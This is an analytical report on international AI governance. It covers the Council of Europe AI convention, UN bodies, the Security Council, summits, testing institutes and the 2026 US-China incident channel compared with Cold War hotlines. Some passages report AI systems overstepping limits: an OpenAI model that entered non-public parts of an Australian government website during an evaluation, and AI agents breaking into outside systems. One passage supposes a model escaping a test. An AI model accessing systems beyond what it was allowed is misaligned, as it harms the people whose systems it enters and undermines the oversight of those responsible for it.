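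Some websites wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) includes an August 2025 update saying that the convention had enough ratifications and would take effect on 1 November 2025. It lists Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified, but Britain and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed.

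The delay is not yet unusual. The Budapest Convention also needed five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, and took about two years and seven months to enter into force. The AI convention has been open for signature for two years and three months.

### Is it too vague, and too weak on companies?

The drafting history gives some support to both of the critics' complaints. The early drafts applied "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors" and used the terms "AI provider" and "AI user". The July 2023 draft dropped this direct regulation of companies, and no later version restored it. Campaign groups blamed countries outside the Council of Europe, above all the United States, for weakening the safeguards and for shutting the groups out of the drafting sessions.

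Outsiders cannot fully check that account, because governments' positions remain secret. The Council of Europe allowed 68 representatives of civil society and industry to take part as observers, but the drafting group met in private. Stoyanova asked for the records in 2025 and the secretariat refused. The secrecy predates this treaty, as the organisation rejected a proposal to publish such records in the 1960s.

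Stoyanova criticises the convention as vague because it uses "risks", "adverse impacts" and "potential to interfere" without explaining how they differ. She also doubts that it fills the gap it was meant to fill. A preparatory study in December 2020 called for more concrete human rights obligations for AI, yet Article 4 mainly requires states to respect the obligations they already have.

The drafters reply that they kept the principles general so that states could apply them flexibly as the technology changed. The explanatory report says the duty concerning companies binds every party, though the measures may vary. It adds that if a government does not apply the convention's rules to companies, the drafters expect it to develop its approach over time. The 2020 study gave three reasons for a framework treaty: detailed duties might be premature, states would join a looser text more readily,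 and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

Some of these reasons are weaker now. It was easier to call detailed duties premature in 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, than it is now that the EU has detailed rules in law. The looser text did attract signatures from the United States and Japan, but neither has ratified it.

Stoyanova makes a better case for general wording by comparing the convention with the AI Act. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, but a system used in a sensitive area such as asylum can avoid that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a "narrow procedural task". The convention's general duties have no such exception. This is a fair point about Article 4 and the principles, but a weaker one about remedies, where the convention has its own "significantly affect" test and leaves each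 party to apply it.

The general wording may also be useful in court. The European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova expects the AI convention's principles to help the court develop more precise standards. A person refused asylum or benefits with the help of AI could then gain from the treaty through the court, whose judgments bind governments. That would do more for individuals than a report to the Conference of the Parties, though it would do little against a dangerous model that has not yet harmed anyone.

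## What can the United Nations do about AI safety?

The United Nations can study the dangers of AI and bring governments together to discuss them. It has not imposed any rules on AI and is unlikely to do so soon. Most of the work falls to two new bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which cannot make binding rules and are not allowed to deal with military AI. The Security Council could legally order states to act, but the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, can each veto its decisions.

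| UN body | Who takes part | Strongest thing it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Publish an assessment of the evidence | No policy recommendations |
| Global Dialogue | All member states and outside groups | Agree "common understandings" in 2027 | No binding decisions |
| General Assembly | All 193 member states | Launch treaty negotiations by majority vote | Cannot oblige states to join a treaty |
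| Security Council | 15 states | Order every state to act against a threat to peace | Veto by any of five permanent members |

### The Scientific Panel

The Panel and the Dialogue both come from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Assembly set them up in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It did so without a vote, although a quarrel followed.

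The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, which stops American and Chinese researchers from dominating the Panel. UN employees cannot serve, and members must keep disclosing any conflicts of interest.

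The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It publishes one summary report a year and shorter briefs on particular subjects, and its co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can report that methods for controlling AI agents are unreliable, but it cannot tell governments to restrict those agents. The resolution also gives it no right to test a model or demand information from a company. This is a serious handicap because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them.

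Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, chair the Panel and presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the report's findings. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to make good rules but may be too late to act if they wait until the evidence is clear.

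Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise the Panel's work on evidence. Their mandate left them little choice, but their argument is good. If the Panel told the US government to slow AI development, the government would probably stop listening to it altogether. The Panel is also freer than the UN's climate panel in one respect, because governments must approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, and resolution 79/325 doesn't require this for the Panel.

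Funding is a weak point. The resolution directs the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and encourages donations from states, foundations and companies. An AI company could therefore help pay for a panel that assesses the risks of its products. As a safeguard, donors' contributions must be public.

### Why military AI is off limits

Resolution 79/325 restricts the work of both bodies to "the non-military domain". A June 2025 draft on the UN's website applied the limit only to the resolution itself, which "does not touch" military AI. Negotiators extended it to the two bodies' later work in the adopted text. The limit appears in the preamble, where the Assembly gives its reasons, rather than among the numbered decisions, but the Assembly created both bodies, so they can't easily ignore it.

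The line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw for frontier models. Criminals and armies could both use a model that can break into a power company's network. The Panel can assess the danger from criminals but not from armies, although the technical questions are almost the same. Governments discuss military AI in other UN forums, including the talks on autonomous weapons.

### What happened in Geneva?

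The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its agenda covers safe AI, human rights, help for developing countries, open-source models and making countries' rules compatible. Companies, researchers and campaign groups attend alongside governments. Each year's two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Tanner and colleagues describe the session as the first AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, though attendance was a little lower than that implies.

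The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments may still care about safety, but for a country with few data centres or AI specialists, lack of access is the more immediate problem. Capacity-building also matters for safety, because it is hard to supervise a technology without people who understand it.

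The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about economic growth, wider use of AI and liberty. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, stressed the need for independent scientific evidence and warned of a race to the bottom. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a global system for governing AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres also announced a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, a capacity-building network and an initiative on environmental transparency.

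The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so closing them will take investment and cooperation.
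- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Governments are unlikely to object to any of these. None of the four areas of agreement deals specifically with catastrophic misuse or loss of control, even though "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI was one of the session's four themes.

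### What will the second Dialogue have to produce?

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. López and Tammsaar could write their summary without every government's approval, but their successors must hold consultations to get governments to agree on the wording of non-binding "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI.

The common understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues expect the review to coincide with the May meeting, but resolution 79/325 schedules it for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue, and on what terms. The resolution calls the Dialogue annual but sets venues only for 2026 and 2027. Some participants at a July forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise took this to mean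 the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

The UN will also have a new Secretary-General by then, because Guterres steps down at the end of 2026. His fund and pledges will depend on whether his successor wants to spend time on them.

### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The Security Council, unlike the Panel and the Dialogue, can consider military matters. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024. The US position has since hardened. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a Council meeting in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized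 control and global governance of AI".

France used its presidency of the Council to call another meeting on 23 September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It was a briefing, meant for members to hear evidence and state their positions, not to vote on a text.

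France argued that AI falls within the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security because it gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Liberia's ambassador also considered AI clearly the Council's business and warned against waiting for a collapse before organising a defence.

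Kratsios replied that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected the idea that rapid progress was a reason to pause. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this position to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which associated many international efforts with "burdensome regulations", with values at odds with American ones, and with growing Chinese influence. The administration would rather set standards by exporting American technology. Kratsios has also complained that the Global Dialogue helps to maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", as TheNigeriaLawyer reported from the AI summit in New Delhi.

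China took nearly the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned major powers against using AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and called the technology "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He wanted more open-source cooperation and public regulation of technology companies. China thus supports a larger UN role, but this does not commit it to international limits on its own developers, and much of its case concerns access to AI and American dominance.

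Russia's position was closer to that of the United States than its quarrels with the West might suggest. Its deputy ambassador stressed human control of AI but said each state should set its own controls. He also wanted international talks to remain between governments and make decisions by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

The Council also heard from Bengio and three company heads. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, warned of growing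 inequality between the few companies and countries with powerful AI and everyone else.

All four wanted better international reporting of AI incidents. Governments could arrange that without a Security Council order, so it is one of the more realistic ideas from the meeting.

### What could the Council legally order?

The Security Council has much stronger legal powers than any other body in this field. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it can determine that a situation is a threat to international peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, and the Council has read the term broadly, applying it in 2014 to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. A dangerous AI system could therefore qualify even if no state had attacked another.

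The Council can then order measures such as trade sanctions under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter duties override those in other treaties. The usual bar on UN intervention in a state's domestic affairs does not apply to these enforcement measures.

The most useful precedent is Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. The Council could use the same method to require every state to punish people who use AI to develop such weapons or to make companies protect dangerous models from theft. It could also order states to stop exporting AI chips to a particular country. Governments would have to turn each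 order into domestic law, because the Council's orders are addressed mainly to states and would not regulate companies directly.

A binding Security Council decision needs nine votes out of 15 and no vote against from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. An abstention by one of the five does not block it. The Charter requires a state to abstain when it is a party to a dispute that the Council is trying to settle peacefully, but that rule does not cover enforcement measures. The United States and China could therefore each veto limits on their own companies. Together they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an order that exempted either country would leave a large share of that power unrestricted.

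The veto does not apply to procedural votes, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda. France could therefore hold its meeting even if the United States objected, but it could not turn the discussion into a rule.

The most plausible exception is a narrow Security Council order about terrorists and biological weapons. The Council adopted resolution 1540 unanimously, and a version for AI could leave frontier developers largely alone. The United States would still have to accept that a UN rule on one misuse of AI is not the "global governance" it opposes. There is also little sign of a wider push within the Council. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that when Slovenia initiated a joint statement on AI and security in December 2025, only three other members supported it, and France was the only permanent member among them.

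### Why did states vote on a Russian draft?

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, and Russia used this to its advantage in late November 2026. It brought a draft resolution on AI to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported 42 abstentions.

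The draft looks mild. According to РАПСИ, it is about supporting the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI and development, and, like resolution 79/325, it leaves out military uses. One of its 13 points requires respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Western governments are unlikely to have found that point reassuring, because the draft's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

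The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. That process is probably the review of the Global Digital Compact. Britain said the vote itself proved that the text lacked consensus. Canada spoke for Australia and New Zealand as well, and objected mostly to the procedure. Other countries that voted against the draft included Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay.

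Russia denied that the draft would duplicate existing work. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the vote as a victory for countries that do not want a few states and corporations to dictate the digital future. Some countries outside the Western group had concerns of their own. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

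Kommersant reports that the full Assembly will consider the draft in December. Adopting it would not give the Panel or the Dialogue any power over states. The political damage is probably greater than the legal effect, because the two bodies, which all members accepted without a vote in 2025, are now the subject of a contested vote.

The resolution that launched the UN cybercrime talks in 2019 also received 79 votes. Russia has not proposed an AI treaty in this draft, but the Assembly could open negotiations on one in the same way.

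### Does universal membership help or hinder?

The case for involving the UN is that a failure in an American or Chinese model could harm people in any country, yet most governments have no say over how companies build these models. The Center on International Cooperation sees the UN's advantage as combining universal membership with political legitimacy, with all countries taking part on formally equal terms. Some participants at the July forum in Geneva saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to influence the rules. Interest is widespread, with AI mentioned in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022.

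The objection is that a text acceptable to everyone will contain very little. The Center on International Cooperation acknowledges this problem too, and the four areas of agreement from Geneva are good evidence of it. Hickok and colleagues are more hopeful and see growing convergence on a human rights-based approach to AI. That looks optimistic given the Second Committee's vote two weeks after they published, especially since the disputed text itself contained human rights language.

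Requiring consensus, rather than universal membership itself, forces states down to the weakest text they will all accept. The General Assembly can also vote, and a majority could endorse a much stronger text on frontier safety. But the United States and China would be free to ignore it, so it may not reach the companies building frontier models. For AI safety in the narrow sense, the stronger text is not obviously better than broad agreement on a weak one.

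The Panel largely avoids this trade-off because its experts can publish findings without governments' agreement. It is therefore the part of the UN system most likely to be useful on safety in the near term, provided companies give it good enough evidence. A sensible test for the Dialogue in May 2027 would be whether governments can agree on a definition of an AI incident. They would have to settle something specific, but none of them would have to slow down their AI companies.

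## What have smaller groups of states agreed on AI safety?

The main AI agreements that smaller groups of states have reached outside the UN are not legally binding, except for the Council of Europe's AI convention. Summits have produced declarations, government institutes test AI models together, and the G7 has a code of conduct for developers. In September 2026 the United States and China promised to set up a channel for AI incidents. That promise may prove the most important, because companies in those two countries build most frontier models, but it is also one of the vaguest. The Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance moving at three levels that month: among coalitions of like-minded states, between the United States and China, and in UN processes open to all states.

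### The AI summits

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Recognition of severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Plans for shared risk thresholds, and safety pledges by companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
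| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | A declaration mainly on access to AI and its benefits |

The Bletchley Declaration is still the clearest joint statement by the United States and China about frontier models. It says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentionally or not. Governments promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, but none promised to restrict a model. Governments at the summit also commissioned an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel.

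The most specific promises came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

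On paper, that is a stricter limit than any government has accepted at a summit. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and several had not published a framework by the Paris deadline. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop shared thresholds in time for the Paris summit, but governments did not agree on any there.

The hosts in Paris gave more attention to jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States refused to endorse the statement. Britain refused too, because it thought the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Both countries endorsed the later New Delhi declaration, but it is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its initiatives are voluntary.

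The summits have therefore gained supporters but lost much of their original focus. This is partly because they have no permanent secretariat or charter, so the host largely chooses the agenda. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. It could return frontier safety to the agenda, but would risk losing American support again.

### Government institutes that test models together

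Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. These are government teams of technical specialists who test models and study how to make them safer. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member.

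In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names, and are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name describes its work quite well, because its members compare ways of measuring what models can do and leave rules to their governments.

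Members have run several joint tests. In 2025, for example, they tested AI agents in different languages for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security risks. The main aim was to improve the testing methods rather than rank the models. Seemingly minor choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets at a task, can change the result, so two governments may reach different conclusions about the same model unless they agree on these details.

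This work is less visible than a summit declaration but probably more useful, because a future treaty limiting dangerous capabilities would need a reliable way to measure them. However, the network cannot order a company to submit a model or delay a release, and its members' access to unreleased models depends largely on voluntary agreements. China's absence is also a serious limitation, since no test method can become a shared standard for frontier models without Chinese institutions.

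### The Hiroshima process and the OECD

The G7 (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, with the EU also taking part) began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. That October its members agreed on 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, report publicly on its abilities and limits, share information about incidents, and protect models from theft. A "Friends Group" of more than 50 countries supports the process.

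Without reporting, it would be hard to tell whether the code was more than a public statement, so the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they carry out the code, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round, and the OECD publishes their answers.

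Because the reports are public, outsiders can compare companies and notice evasive answers. But taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the answers, so a company that only describes careful tests could produce a report similar to one from a company that runs them.

OECD members adopted AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The principles call for AI that is transparent, robust, secure and accountable. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but it creates a political expectation that governments will follow it. The OECD's work has been influential because it supplied wording that other negotiators could use. The G20, which includes China, based its own 2019 principles on the OECD's, and the AI convention borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system.

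The OECD's work on incidents could be useful in the same way. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, for example to people's health, their rights or critical infrastructure. It defined a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In 2025 it proposed a common format for reporting incidents. The United States and China have not yet publicly explained which events their new channel should cover, and they could sensibly start with the distinction between incidents and hazards.

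### China's proposed organisation

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. China wants the headquarters to be there. Li spoke three days after the US government published its AI Action Plan, and he probably meant to draw a contrast with it. The plan described AI largely as a race to win, while Li talked about access to AI and warned that it could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. President Xi Jinping promoted the organisation again that November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea.

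China presents it mainly as a way to help developing countries get computing power, skills and open-source models. A governance plan published at the same conference also supports risk assessment and common safety standards, but neither the plan nor Li's proposal sets binding limits on frontier developers.

The proposal appeals to governments that feel excluded from the G7 and the network of institutes. Its value for AI safety in the narrow sense would depend on whether Chinese developers had to share test results or report incidents through it. Without such duties, it would mainly be a development body in which China had a great deal of influence. The United States would be very unlikely to join in either case, because it rejects international control of AI even in bodies where it has a veto.

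### What did the United States and China agree in September 2026?

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of US administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the dialogue was staffed.

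Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

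Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. The table compares the American wording, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

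| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
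| Channel | Agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is that the White House reported an agreement by both sides to use the term "super intelligence", which does not appear in China's list. Trump prefers this term for AI in general because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The difference probably has no practical effect as long as both governments mean the same technology, but it could matter if one of them later argued that an incident with an ordinary AI system fell outside the deal.

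The two texts match closely on the channel. Both governments agreed "to establish" it, so it did not exist yet. Each government published its own summary of a few sentences, so the deal looks like a political understanding and not a treaty. Either government could drop it without breaking international law.

According to China's list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) treats this as a separate commitment from the AI channel. An AI system could easily cause a military scare, so the two governments will have to decide whether to respond through the AI channel, the military one, or both.

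The United States and China also seem to want different things from the dialogue. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios supported talks with China but rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A warning system can work despite that disagreement, because neither government has to accept the other's view of global rules.

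### Did the November talks take place?

Bessent gave the fullest public account of American plans in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, but warned that both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

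Bessent described a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This is more specific than the September texts, and it makes the country where a model comes from responsible for the warning. That is sensible because its government is more likely to learn of a problem early. China's public summary did not include this point or the plan to exchange testing practices.

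Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Yonhap had interpreted the September promise of another exchange as referring to this meeting, and if that is right, the two governments kept that promise. It is much less clear that officials held a working session of the dialogue. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for one, and neither the Chinese account of the summit nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mentioned a session or any progress on the channel.

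Accounts of what the leaders agreed also differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump telling NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI the same day.

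Bessent claimed a larger result. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The narrower version would not rule out autonomous weapons in smaller operations.

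If China confirmed either version, the agreement would go well beyond the Lima understanding, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua did not mention military AI in its account of the meeting, so for now it is safer to treat the agreement as Bessent's description of a conversation.

The summit did not ease the competition over technology. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remain.

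### What have the two governments left open?

The United States and China have not publicly said which incidents would trigger a warning. The American proposal of 20 September covered incidents that could threaten national security. Five days later the White House referred only to "SI incidents", and in November Bessent spoke of "serious" ones. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what information each side would give the other.

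A case in Australia shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a government website for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If the website had been Chinese, an American official could reasonably have decided the incident was too minor for a warning, and a Chinese official who found the intrusion first could reasonably have suspected American spies.

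Timing is another difficulty. Australia's prime minister publicly disclosed the intrusion on 23 September, about three months after it happened. A government cannot warn anyone about an incident until it knows about it, and the company running the model will often know first. Lim and Kok identify the plan's lack of private-sector involvement as a gap. For the channel to work, both governments would probably need to require their own developers to report serious incidents quickly.

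Neither government has announced who will staff the channel. The US Treasury and China's top economic official handled the September negotiations, which gives the talks political weight, but neither is an obvious contact for a technical alert in the middle of the night. The collapse of the Geneva dialogue is a reason to assign the channel to a permanent office rather than to a few political appointees.

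The published texts also contain no duty to answer. This is a particular worry with China. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In both cases the two sides had a way to communicate, but the Chinese leadership did not want to talk yet.

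Supporters of the channel reply that it does not depend on friendship. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two countries need only recognise their shared vulnerabilities. He recommends named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures to help officials establish facts and intentions early. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details, according to EconoTimes.

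The sceptics mostly doubt that anyone will use a notification system. Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks one could easily be set up but asks whether the two sides would use it effectively. On 8 September, three US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, a charge China called groundless. A company or government that fears theft and sanctions has good reasons not to report an embarrassing failure.

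Sun's argument is stronger for accidents than for deliberate acts. If an American model escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese network, both governments would want China to know that nobody had ordered an attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of misreading. He argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice or responding to it.

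### What do earlier hotlines suggest?

The usual comparison is with the US–Soviet hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to transmit, translate and decode. The governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to create a direct link for emergencies. It carried written messages by teleprinter rather than voice calls, partly because text lowered the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think.

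The memorandum was much more practical than the September 2026 texts. Its annex specified the equipment, the cable route from Washington to Moscow and a backup radio circuit. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Operators tested the line constantly. The line opened on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the signing. About ten weeks have now passed since the AI deal, and neither government has announced that the AI channel is open.

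The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when the US and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why US aircraft were flying towards the area. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but not why they were flying there. An AI warning would also be meant to explain an alarming event before the other side draws its own conclusion.

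The 1963 memorandum neither listed events that required a message nor obliged either country to answer. The two countries dealt with the first gap eight years later, in a separate agreement in September 1971. It required each to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create such a risk.

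AI is developing so fast that the United States and China may not be able to wait that long, but they could follow the same order. Opening a line with a rough list of examples would be better than delaying it until both sides agree on a perfect definition. But nuclear incidents were easier to define, because there are few nuclear weapons, governments own all of them, and an explosion is hard to overlook. Private companies run most AI systems, and harmful behavior may at first look like an ordinary software fault.

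The US–Russian cyber line is closer in subject to the AI channel, but less encouraging. In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin announced that their countries' computer emergency teams would share technical information, the centres that already exchanged nuclear notifications would also handle cyber incidents, and two senior security officials would have a direct link. The arrangement used existing equipment and staff already on duty around the clock, so it avoided the staffing question that the AI channel still faces. Wider cyber talks between the two countries broke down within a year, after Russia annexed Crimea, but the link stayed in place.

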